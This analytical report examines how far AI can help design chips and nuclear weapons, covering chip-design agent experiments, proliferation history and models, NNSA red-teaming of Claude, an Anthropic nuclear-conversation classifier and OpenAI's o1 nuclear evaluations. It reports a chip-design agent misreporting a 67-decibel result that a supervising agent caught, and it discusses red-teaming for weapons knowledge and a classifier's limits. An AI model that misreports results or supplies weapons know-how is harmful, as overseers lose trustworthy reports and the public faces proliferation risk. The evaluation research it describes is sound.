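Both accounts come from a company describing its own product. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) gives more independent evidence, on a type of circuit where layout matters more. Yoshioka asked agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 to design an analogue-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number. The agents used SKY130, a public design kit for a real 130-nanometre process. The converter had to reach a signal quality of at least 60 decibels in a simulation that included the unwanted electrical effects of its own wiring.

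One agent received a cleaned-up version of a converter that Yoshioka's group had already designed for another process. It finished in 18.9 hours, and its converter had a signal quality of 63.7 decibels. A second agent had no reference design but followed a prescribed working method and finished in 26.8 hours with help from a stronger model. The third received only the specification. It needed help from the stronger model and four pieces of advice from a human designer, and still missed the deadline. Its converter fell 0.1 decibels short and was too slow when the simulation assumed slow transistors. The reference design made little difference to the circuit diagram, but the agents without it produced layouts 1.6 to 2.8 times as large as the first agent's. Even the successful agent had some human help, because Yoshioka gave all three the same layout advice and a fixed series of questions about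 their work.

The first agent also found and fixed a fault in its first layout, which reached only 57.7 decibels. By removing one unwanted effect at a time, it traced the loss to stray coupling in the capacitor wiring. It rearranged the capacitors and predicted 63.9 decibels for the new layout, and the full simulation gave 63.6. But it had earlier reported 67 decibels for the faulty version because one of its programs had mishandled the coupling. A separate supervising agent, which recalculated the results from raw data, helped uncover the error. Yoshioka considers independent checking essential. His simulations left out electrical noise and random differences between transistors, so the real converter could perform worse.

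Confidentiality limits all this work because commercial foundries don't let customers send the foundries' design kits to a cloud-based model. Yoshioka therefore tested models on university servers with a commercial 65-nanometre kit. Kimi K3 passed five of six tasks and MiniMax M3 passed two. Both failed the debugging task, which required finding the cause of a fault from its symptoms.

### How much of this has reached silicon

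*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) notes that an earlier project, Chip-Chat, submitted a small processor for manufacture in SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. A person and a language model had designed the processor together, and it went on a shuttle run, in which many customers share the cost of a wafer. Tom's Hardware therefore overstates the case when it says that no other AI-designed chip has reached physical silicon either.

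Students have used the same route. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes eleven designs that passed their final checks and were sent for fabrication. Students used a language model to write and revise the code, and mentors and professional engineers finalised nine of the designs. The paper states that this does not amount to a model autonomously designing a correct chip. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026), eight groups of high-school students with no experience each produced a simple display chip design in a 90-minute session. They relied on their software and the foundry's kit for most of the difficult work, so the result is good evidence that AI can help novices design simple chips but weak evidence about what a model could do alone.

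FPGAs let designers test a chip design in hardware without waiting for a fab to make it. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended a basic processor and measured its speed on an FPGA board. A person set the goals, suggested major features, approved the work and decided when to stop. According to their log, the agents that did the detailed work ran 115 simulations and only four tests on the board.

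AI generated its first processors without language models. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes one that AI generated in under five hours from examples of inputs and outputs. The processor ran Linux and performed about as well as an Intel 80486SX from the early 1990s.

If a chip from a shuttle run works, the design has succeeded, but this does little to make AI independent of human chipmakers, because SkyWater's engineers had the manufacturing process running before the model wrote any code.

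### Engineers against algorithms: the Lam Research contest

In manufacturing, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) compared human engineers with algorithms. The study, by the etching-machine maker Lam Research, turned the search for a process recipe into a game in which players had to etch a deep, narrow hole through a film of silicon dioxide. Players chose 11 settings, including pressure, power, gas flows and wafer temperature, and a simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements. The game ended when all six measurements met the target.

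The game charged realistic prices of $1,000 per recipe for the wafer and measurements, plus $1,000 per batch of recipes for running the machine. The aim was to reach the target as cheaply as possible. About one random recipe in 33,000 would have met the target, so guessing would have cost more than $33 million on average.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They usually changed one or two settings at a time, and they made quick progress at first but struggled at the end to get all the measurements right at the same time. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. The senior engineers spent roughly half as much as the juniors for the same progress. This difference is one of the few measurements of what experience adds in this work, since both groups had the scientific training that books and universities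 provide.

They competed against three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that statistically estimates how the settings affect the result and uses that estimate to choose the next experiment. The algorithms were given no information about etching. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times, starting each run with 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The researchers let one of the other runs continue past the $105,000 limit, and it eventually succeeded at a cost of $739,000.

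The algorithms were at a disadvantage unrelated to their skill because they tried one recipe per batch, at $2,000 per recipe, while the engineers averaged four per batch, at $1,250 per recipe. But even at the lower price, the long attempt would have cost several times the engineer's total.

Kanarik and colleagues then combined the best engineer with the algorithms. The engineer started the work, narrowed the range of each setting and handed the results to an algorithm, which made the remaining choices. When the handover came very early, the algorithms usually did worse than the engineer alone. At the best handover point, the best algorithm cut the median total cost to $52,000, about half the engineer's cost when working alone. Later handovers cost more because the engineer's extra experiments gave the algorithm little useful data.

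The engineer therefore contributed most where the range of possibilities was widest, and the algorithm where precise adjustment mattered. How far this carries over to real fabs is less certain, because no player etched a real wafer and Gottscho, who helped to create the simulator, acknowledges in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development* that it is not precisely predictive. The benchmark also rests on the single best result among six engineers. The comparison is dated too, because a current language model has been trained on a great deal of text about plasma etching and would not start from nothing. These algorithms' failure in the early stage therefore doesn't show that a current model would fail there.

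### Language models and process recipes

More recent work on etching still often begins with limits set by people. Human engineers specified the allowed range for each setting in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025), which uses AI to generate etching recipes. Setting these ranges can be a large contribution. In the Lam game, the expert's narrower ranges made a random recipe about 90 times as likely to succeed.

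*VPEvolve* (2026) gives a language model a different part of a process engineer's job. Optical effects distort very small patterns when a lithography machine prints them, so engineers alter the pattern on the mask to compensate. Software makes the alterations by following an engineer's instructions, which the industry also calls a recipe. In VPEvolve, a language model writes and revises these instructions. The researchers gave it process manuals and programs for analysing the layout, and a commercial program from Siemens calculated how each version would print. The model can therefore learn from its mistakes as easily as in chip design. But the feedback comes from software rather than printed wafers, so the score is only as good as the Siemens program's predictions.

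Writing a complete process flow, the ordered list of steps that turn a blank wafer into finished chips, is much closer to designing a fab. Language models can draft one with surprising fluency, according to *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), but the drafts contain steps that the fab's machines can't carry out, settings outside the tested range, and sequences that overheat or contaminate the wafer. The paper proposes connecting the model to a program that rejects such steps. This should remove the obvious errors, but the program can enforce only rules that are already known, and many of the rules for a new leading-edge process can't be worked out until wafers have been made with it.

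*AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (2026) is more hopeful. It suggests that a language model trained on results from TCAD, software that simulates how transistors form and behave, could one day act like a consulting firm for semiconductor problems. The training would need a large shared database, which the researchers have only started to build.

Fabs also use machine learning to detect faults. *EPreNet*, a paper on predicting the shape of etched features, describes systems that use sensor readings or images to identify drifting machines and abnormal results. Each of these programs is trained for one purpose and, like any system trained on a fab's logs, is most useful where the process already runs.

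Some algorithms have worked on real material. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* used Bayesian optimisation to tune four settings for depositing films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. The researchers extracted a rule from the results, and a person who followed it without the algorithm nearly matched the original quality after 58 trials. This supports the idea that some know-how is a pattern nobody has written down yet. But the study covered only one film and four settings, a tiny fraction of what a leading-edge process requires.

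None of these benchmarks and experiments tests whether a model can design a whole fab, or a complete process flow that somebody then runs on wafers. Companies may have private tests of this kind. The chip-design scores can't replace such a test, because every task in VerilogEval and CVDP takes an existing fab for granted, and a model could get full marks on both without being able to describe how to make a transistor.

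## What limits a nuclear weapons programme and what AI could change

In a nuclear weapons programme, as in the chip industry, designing the product is a separate job from running the plants. The plants that produce the fissile material have historically cost far more than the weapon's design. If that is still true, a language model that could answer every question about weapon physics correctly would remove only a small part of the work.

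### Where the money and the years went

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* uses the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission to break down spending on the wartime US project that built the first atomic bombs. By the end of 1945 the project had cost $1.89 billion, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the enrichment plants, accounted for 63 per cent, and Hanford in Washington State, the site of the plutonium-producing reactors, for another 21 per cent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4 per cent, and adding the separate research and development budget still leaves the figure below 8 per cent.

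These shares probably overstate how expensive material would be for a later programme. The United States was in a hurry and didn't know which production method would work, so it built three different enrichment plants as well as the reactors. Spending is also a poor measure of difficulty, because even the best physicists cost much less than a factory. Dennis recalls in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, that theorists expected the bomb to be simple once they had enough material. But the plutonium bomb took the full resources of Los Alamos, and its designers weren't sure it would work until they tested it in July 1945.

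Every programme needs fissile material, and nobody can produce it by calculation alone. A physicist can correct a mistake on paper in an afternoon, but a state has to build a production plant and then run it reliably for months. Production is also harder to hide than the final work on a weapon. Allison and Herzog point out that enrichment and reprocessing either need large facilities or give off emissions that outsiders can detect, whereas a state can do the final work in small laboratories. International inspectors have therefore concentrated on the material.

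*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), by the political scientist Hymans, gives the length of 17 national programmes, counted from the decision to seek a bomb until the first successful test, the deployment of weapons without a test, or the end of the attempt. South Africa started in 1974 and succeeded in five years. Pakistan started in 1972 and took 18 years. Iraq started in 1982 and gave up after nine years, while Libya started in 1970 and gave up after 33.

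These totals don't separate the years spent on material from the years spent on the weapon. Hymans reports that specialists generally consider the material the hardest step, but two of his cases, India and Pakistan, suggest that material alone isn't enough. India was the only country on his list with ready access to separated fissile material when it started, and it still took ten years to test a device. According to news reports that Dennis cites with some caution, in 1982 China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a bomb.

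### What three physicists could do on paper

From 1964 to 1967, the US government ran the Nth Country Experiment at the Livermore laboratory in California. The name refers to whichever unknown country might be next to get the bomb. The experiment tested whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could produce a credible design using only unclassified information (Nuclear Museum, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

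The laboratory chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team could use published literature and get unclassified technical help, including computing. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, reports that the laboratory carefully kept the team away from its experts. The team could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a reaction as small as a raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track.

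The work took three years instead of the planned one. The laboratory concluded that the design was credible, and Dobson later said that James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the project's report, told the team the bomb would have exploded. In the experiment's estimate of what the imaginary country would have to spend, the main expense was making the fissile material.

A very small team was able to design a nuclear weapon almost sixty years before anyone had a capable language model, but few organisations could have assembled that team. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because all three members ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had a weapons laboratory's computers and library, and nobody ever built their device. Their success is good evidence about designing a weapon but almost none about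 building enrichment plants, reactors or reprocessing plants, which was not part of the experiment.

This result means that secrecy about basic weapon physics can't be the main barrier to proliferation, so a model that reproduced that physics would change less than its users might imagine. But if AI allowed people well below the top quarter to do the same work, many more groups could get as far as a credible design.

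### Knowledge that can be lost

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, use the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers to argue that tacit knowledge, which exists only in people, is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They argue that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented", and building them later would partly resemble inventing them again.

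In the Nth Country Experiment, three physicists new to weapons work produced a design without any contact with experienced designers. But they had years of research training, so their success doesn't show that practical skill is unnecessary. Dennis notes that newcomers to weapons work still need such skill in the fields it draws on. The experiment also ended with a paper design, before anyone had to machine a part or find out why a component failed.

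Past weapons programmes provide better tests, because several teams had excellent documents and then had to build a bomb. The Soviet Union received detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. It still needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, largely because it had to create a nuclear industry. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, and Fuchs later worked in its programme, but it still had to work out much of the process again after the United States ended cooperation in 1946.

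Livermore is an even closer comparison, since its designers worked in the same country as Los Alamos and had access to all its written knowledge. Their first two tests in the 1950s failed badly, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. The comparison is flawed because Livermore had deliberately chosen designs and materials that Los Alamos hadn't tried, and it might have failed less badly if it had copied existing ones.

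Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail in its early stages. The Soviet and British programmes support this milder conclusion, since both succeeded. Even MacKenzie and Spinardi, who believe the world could forget how to build the bomb, describe building it again as reinvention. People who know something is possible can often reinvent it.

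AI's effect depends partly on why nobody has written this knowledge down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi, who leave the reason open, writing that such knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If it can be put into words but hasn't been, a model could learn it from good enough records of the work, just as software might learn from a fab's logs. Dennis describes a similar change in biology, where laboratories copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction once depended on a technician with "golden hands" but now buy a machine that does the job.

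The technicians' skill could be built into a machine because thousands of laboratories used the method and shared what they learned. Few people have designed nuclear weapons, and their governments keep the records secret. Dennis estimates that the United States had only about 50 fully experienced designers even at the height of the Cold War, and that the laboratories needed roughly ten years to train each one. An outside AI company therefore has very little to train a model on, and the governments that have the records already have nuclear weapons.

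### Why many programmes failed

Hymans finds that nuclear programmes became slower as the science spread, which suggests that shortage of knowledge was not the main obstacle. All seven programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by the time he wrote, in about 17 years on average, and Iran's was still undecided. Most of the countries that started later had already run at least a research reactor for years.

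Hymans attributes much of this to management. He argues that scientists and engineers do careful work for years only if their leaders respect their professional judgement, and that rulers in states with weak institutions often interfere. They may set impossible deadlines or promote loyal people over competent ones, and the staff then lose interest or conceal problems. In Yugoslavia, one of his examples, Tito ordered his generals to pursue a bomb after India's test in 1974, but they did not produce one, according to a review of the book by the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Hymans contrasts this with China, where Mao wanted the bomb badly but the programme's director, Nie Rongzhen, had the freedom to manage the scientists well.

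Other explanations fit the same dates. Export controls, safeguards and inspections became much stricter after 1970, and Hymans acknowledged them in an interview (Keck, 2012, *Jacques E. C. Hymans*). In an ISSF roundtable, Matthew Fuhrmann wanted the book to pay closer attention to alternatives like these, and Gaurav Kampani had doubts about its evidence. Some programmes also ended because of events that good managers couldn't have prevented. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Iraq lost a war in 1991. With only 17 cases, and dates that Hymans admits are unreliable, nobody can measure how much each factor contributed.

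It is still hard to dismiss his main observation that decades of progress in nuclear technology and computing did not make programmes faster. This counts against any prediction that better tools will do so on their own. Earlier predictions of this kind have a poor record. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons now, but President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and in 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling expected that even fairly unindustrialised countries would find bombs easy to produce within 10 or 15 years.

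AI differs from those earlier tools because it might replace some of the staff. A ruler who can't keep good scientists could try to get part of their work from a model, whose output doesn't depend on morale. That would help with calculations, documents and fault-finding, but the programme would still need people to build and maintain its plants. The ruler would also need subordinates willing to report bad news, including errors made by the model.

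### Allison and Herzog's race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog ask whether secret programmes will become harder to detect. They use a model to compare technologies that enable proliferation with those that improve detection. The enabling technologies include AI, simulation software and 3D printing, which may mean that a programme needs fewer experts or smaller facilities. Detection can improve through technologies that include satellites, environmental sampling and software that searches trade data for suspicious purchases.

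Technologies that enable a nuclear weapons programme and those that detect one are expected to improve in different ways. Companies develop the enabling technologies for ordinary customers and improve them continuously. Detection depends on governments and international bodies, which tend to upgrade it in steps after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 led to broader powers for inspectors.

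The model gives each group a score. Enabling technology starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the detectors begin with a lead of 30 points. The enabling score follows an S-shaped curve, growing almost exponentially at first and then levelling off at a ceiling of 120. Allison and Herzog include this ceiling because even extremely capable design software can't remove the limits set by physics and materials. They also include a floor, so that a secret programme always has at least a 10 per cent chance of detection. If G is the enabling score minus the detection score, the chance of detection is:

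chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × G))

The chance falls from about 98 per cent when the detectors lead by ten points to about 12 per cent when they trail by ten. Because this drop is so steep, the model's results depend mainly on when the enabling score overtakes the detection score.

Finally, Allison and Herzog assume that countries together start 0.05 secret weapons programmes a year, or one every 20 years. For each moment, they multiply this rate by the chance of escaping detection, then add up the results over ten years. The total, R(10), is the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade.

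Allison and Herzog combine three speeds of AI progress with two detection policies to get six scenarios. In "Limited AI", enabling technology initially doubles every three years. In "Disruptive AI" it doubles every 25 months, and in "Transformative AI" every seven months. The ordinary detection policy brings two modest upgrades during the decade, while a "moonshot" brings three larger ones, starting in the first year. They then rerun all six scenarios with what they call opportunism, where more countries are tempted to try when enabling technology is far ahead of detection, which can raise the rate of attempts to four times the normal rate.

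To turn R into a probability, they treat attempts as independent and use the Poisson distribution, as in the formula for chip yield. The chance of no undetected attempt is exp(−R), so the chance of at least one is:

probability of at least one = 1 − exp(−R)

If R is 1, the probability is 63 per cent rather than 100 per cent, because an average of one attempt per decade allows for some decades with none and others with two or more. The table gives R(10) for each scenario, with the probability of at least one undetected attempt in brackets.

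| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 (16%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.00 (0%) |
| Disruptive | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| Transformative | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

A rough calculation explains the paper's results under ordinary detection. The enabling score overtakes the detection score after about 6.3 years in the limited scenario, 4.4 in the disruptive one and 1.1 in the transformative one. Detection then soon falls to its 10 per cent floor, and undetected attempts accumulate at 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year. Multiplying this rate by the years left in the decade gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, almost exactly the paper's results.

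The same calculation explains why the moonshot delays the crossing by only about four months against transformative AI. In the limited scenario, the upgrades keep the detectors ahead for the whole decade.

AI's effect in the model is also limited. Without opportunism, R(10) can't exceed 0.45, even if detection is at its floor for all ten years. Transformative AI already gets close to that limit, so even faster progress would add almost nothing. The figure of 1.44 appears only when Allison and Herzog assume that more countries will try. In their model, as in Hymans's history, political decisions matter at least as much as technical ability.

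### Which inputs are judgements

Most of the model's inputs are judgements. Nobody has measured the starting scores of 20 and 50, the ceiling of 120 or the size of the detection upgrades. Allison and Herzog chose the steepness of the detection curve to match the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) target detection rate of 90 per cent, not a measured success rate. They say they based the additional attempts under opportunism on what seemed plausible.

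The rate of attempts has the most evidence behind it. About ten technologically advanced countries know how to produce fissile material but have not built weapons. Allison and Herzog give each a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret programme, or about 0.05 new programmes a year in total. As a check, they count four secret programmes that outsiders have uncovered since 1991. Two of these began before then, and the other two give a similar rate of about 0.06 a year. The count excludes undiscovered programmes, so the true rate could be higher.

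The assumed rates of progress are more doubtful. The disruptive scenario's doubling time is based on the speed-up in computer chips and the interval between two OpenAI models, and the transformative scenario's is based on the growth of certain AI capabilities. None of these measures how well a country can hide an enrichment plant. A model might become twice as good at physics without reducing the plant's size or electricity use. Allison and Herzog argue that AI and 3D printing together could shrink such facilities, but they give no measurement of the reduction.

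The model also does not account for the chance that a programme fails. Allison and Herzog at one point describe R(10) as a count of successful covert attempts, but the formula covers only whether others detect a programme, and a hidden programme can still fail to produce a bomb. Most of the programmes since 1970 that Hymans lists did not succeed. AI might well improve a programme's chance of success, a more direct effect than helping it hide.

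In Allison and Herzog's formula, the risk is proportional to one minus the minimum chance of detection. Raising that minimum from 10 to 15 per cent would therefore cut the risk in the fastest scenarios by only about 6 per cent, not by half as they write. Their finding about opportunism is sounder, since raising the maximum boost from one to five does more than double the risk under transformative AI.

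The model isn't meant as a forecast, so its percentages aren't predictions. Its most useful result is that better detection, if it arrives early, can compensate for moderate improvements in enabling technology. Allison and Herzog also limit the model to AI as a tool for human designers, so it doesn't cover AI systems acting independently.

### The sceptics

Alexander Montgomery, whose work Allison and Herzog discuss, doubts that countries will easily bring new technologies into their nuclear programmes, because complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed the adoption of earlier tools. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because people everywhere already use it. They compare it to drones, which Ukraine's army adopted with the help of hobbyists who raced them. The comparison works for skill in using AI but less well for the rest of a nuclear programme, because hobbyists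 could buy cheap drones and practise with them, while almost nobody can practise running a reprocessing plant.

Two other sceptics, nuclear secrecy historian Alex Wellerstein and retired Los Alamos chemist Cheryl Rofer, found that weapon diagrams drawn by AI models were wrong. A novice might mistake a professional-looking diagram for a working design and spend years following it.

However, pictures are weak evidence about a model's other abilities. An image generator learns what drawings look like, and public drawings of nuclear weapons are mostly simplified or speculative because governments keep the accurate ones secret. A model might draw a device badly and still answer written questions about the physics correctly, just as a good engineer may be unable to sketch.

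An agent that can run calculations may be able to correct a bad first attempt, as Yoshioka's chip-design agent did, but nuclear work offers fewer chances to do this. Dennis cites research showing that between 10 and 30 per cent of US nuclear tests were used to check whether the designers' computer programs made accurate predictions. A newcomer would have no such test results to check its simulations against, so an agent could spend weeks refining a design with a program that was wrong.

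The bad diagrams therefore show that some models failed at drawing, but not what the same or later models could do with text and tools. Determining that requires direct tests by people with access to secret information. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has carried out such tests with AI developers.

### Individuals, armed groups and states

For individuals, Musheno's conclusion about the basement bomb seems right, however good models become at physics. The Nth Country physicists had a credible design in 1967, but their imaginary country would still have needed a plutonium industry to build the weapon. AI might let a less gifted person produce such a design, but it would not supply the fissile material.

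The position of armed groups is less certain. In the early 1980s Schelling expected an organisation other than a government to acquire nuclear weapons by the end of the 1990s, but there is no public evidence that one has. Hymans notes that most writers on the subject think only states can produce fissile material, so a group would have to buy or steal it. If it succeeded, the next obstacle would be the design, where a capable model might replace specialists the group couldn't recruit. Selden, one of the Nth Country physicists, thought a terrorist group could build a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. AI could reduce the technical skill required, which makes protecting existing material more important.

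AI's potential effect varies most among states. The ten or so advanced countries that already know how to produce fissile material have little need for AI, and they don't build weapons mainly because they choose not to. At the other extreme, a government like Libya's could buy equipment and advice for decades and still fail because of poor management, which a model wouldn't fix. AI could make the most difference to a country between these two, with some industry and reasonably competent leadership but too few experienced engineers. Its engineers could check a model's suggestions before relying on them.

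Such help would probably do more to shorten a programme than to make one possible. That still matters because, as Dennis points out, other governments can notice the programme and respond while a country is acquiring tacit knowledge. If AI cut a programme from fifteen years to ten, the work would still be slow and expensive, but other governments would have five fewer years to stop it.

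## What developers and governments have tested on nuclear weapons

Nearly all the people who could reliably judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons work for governments that keep the knowledge secret. As a result, little has been published about testing AI models on this subject, and most of it concerns Anthropic and OpenAI.

In the United States, the law makes such tests hard to run in the open. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person used only public sources. Princeton CITP illustrates this "born secret" rule with the case of Howard Morland, who interviewed scientists and officials and pieced together an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In 1979 a court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing it, after the government argued that explaining certain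 concepts together for the first time was dangerous. A language model might also combine public facts in a new way, and CITP thinks a court could well apply the Act to the result. A company that tested its own model thoroughly might therefore produce secret information if the model answered correctly.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

In April 2024, Anthropic let the government's NNSA begin red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, with experts trying to make the model give dangerous help. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* first revealed the work in November 2024 and reported that the experts had later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, and Anthropic has said that the evaluations continued afterwards.

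Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public knows who did the testing, when it started and the names of two of the models, but not the questions or the scoring. The published accounts refer to weapons development in general, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers asked about enrichment plants and reactors or only about the weapon itself.

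### A filter for conversations

After a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic started building a classifier together. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does with email. This one is a safeguard that flags conversations that might be about developing a nuclear weapon. NNSA used what it had learned from the tests to list signs that distinguish these conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It left out anything too secret for Anthropic to see, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.

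They then needed examples to test the classifier on, but NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts from samples NNSA provided, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. It ran these through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process.

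In the preliminary results that Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. These figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts. Missed dangerous prompts were the only errors, so if h is the dangerous share of the test set:

(1 − 0.948) × h = 1 − 0.962

This makes h about 0.73, so a set of 300 prompts would contain roughly 220 dangerous and 80 harmless ones. The classifier would have missed about 11 of the dangerous prompts.

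Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred would still classify 80 of them correctly about 45 per cent of the time. That error rate would matter a great deal in real use, because very few people who talk to Claude about nuclear subjects are trying to build a bomb. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 conversations it screens are dangerous. The classifier would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right.

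The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second Anthropic tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately dangerous prompts that some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running, sent during a routine exercise. Neither episode shows how many dangerous conversations it misses in real use. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) highlights that it missed 5.2 per cent of dangerous conversations in testing, but that test used artificial prompts that Anthropic itself describes as clear examples.

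All of these figures measure how well the classifier flags conversations that look dangerous. They could be just as good if Claude knew no nuclear physics, because the classifier doesn't test whether the answers would work. It also covers only conversations that pass through a company's own systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere, and Princeton CITP describes filtering for such models as extremely difficult.

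### OpenAI's unclassified test of o1

OpenAI has published more about what a model could do, although the model is now old. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the document that reports the safety tests on its o1 model, includes a section on nuclear and radiological weapons. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

OpenAI recruited nine specialists with government and industry experience. They learned its four-level risk scale (low, medium, high and critical) and took a 20-question quiz on it. They then questioned a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and judged whether it could help someone make a weapon. They held 42 conversations and at first rated four high. Other specialists reviewed those four and lowered them all, so the final ratings were 32 low and 10 medium.

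OpenAI then tested the version with refusal training on the prompts that had led to medium or high ratings. The model refused them all, and OpenAI rated its nuclear risk low. The low rating therefore depends on the refusals, since specialists had considered the same model's answers without refusal training a medium risk.

The card also reports two multiple-choice tests by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The first had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on subjects relevant to proliferation, and o1 did 20 per cent better than the earlier GPT-4o. The second had 87 questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, connecting different fields and doing extra calculations, and o1 scored 70 per cent.

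The 70 per cent score is hard to judge because OpenAI gave no human score for comparison. On its similar test about biological weapons, the median expert scored 57 per cent and the experts' consensus answers scored 80 per cent, but the nuclear questions may have been easier or harder. Choosing the right answer from a list, even on enrichment, is close to the simplest ability that "can design" may refer to.

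OpenAI acknowledged most of these limits. It used no classified information, so it couldn't properly assess some steps in developing a weapon, and it wrote that a comprehensive test would need the Department of Energy's involvement. It concluded only that, as far as it could judge from unclassified information, the released model could not meaningfully help develop a weapon. It also treats all its evaluations as a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting or longer use might bring out more ability. The US and UK AI safety institutes also tested o1 jointly before its release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, but the specialists OpenAI had recruited gave the nuclear ratings.

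### Why OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk

In April 2025, four months after it published the o1 card, OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from the dangerous capabilities it tracks. Its original framework had included them in a tracked category called CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In these areas, OpenAI sets thresholds, tests each new frontier model against them and requires safeguards if a model crosses one.

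Nuclear and radiological capabilities moved to a list of "research categories". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, these are areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. They have no thresholds, and OpenAI promises to work on threat models and better tests for them. To qualify for tracking, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

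- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a route by which AI would cause the harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** the same kind of actor could not have done the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
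- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once it was under way.

OpenAI doesn't go through the five criteria one by one for nuclear weapons, but its explanation is mainly about the difficulty of measurement. It says that basic information about weapon design is public, but the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It therefore concludes that nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting.

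A nuclear explosion clearly meets the criteria of severity and immediacy. Whether AI help would be net new depends on who receives it, since the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design without AI.

Only one part of OpenAI's explanation, the shortage of fissile material, is a reason to think that the risk is low. The other part, the secrecy of weapons knowledge, means that OpenAI can't measure the risk, which might still be high. OpenAI has published no finding that models are harmless, though readers could easily assume it has because nuclear weapons are missing from the tracked list.

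The company still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear requests and tests whether they do. It would also strengthen its safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model could "significantly accelerate" a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". Allison and Herzog describe a similar danger of secret programmes that outsiders fail to notice.

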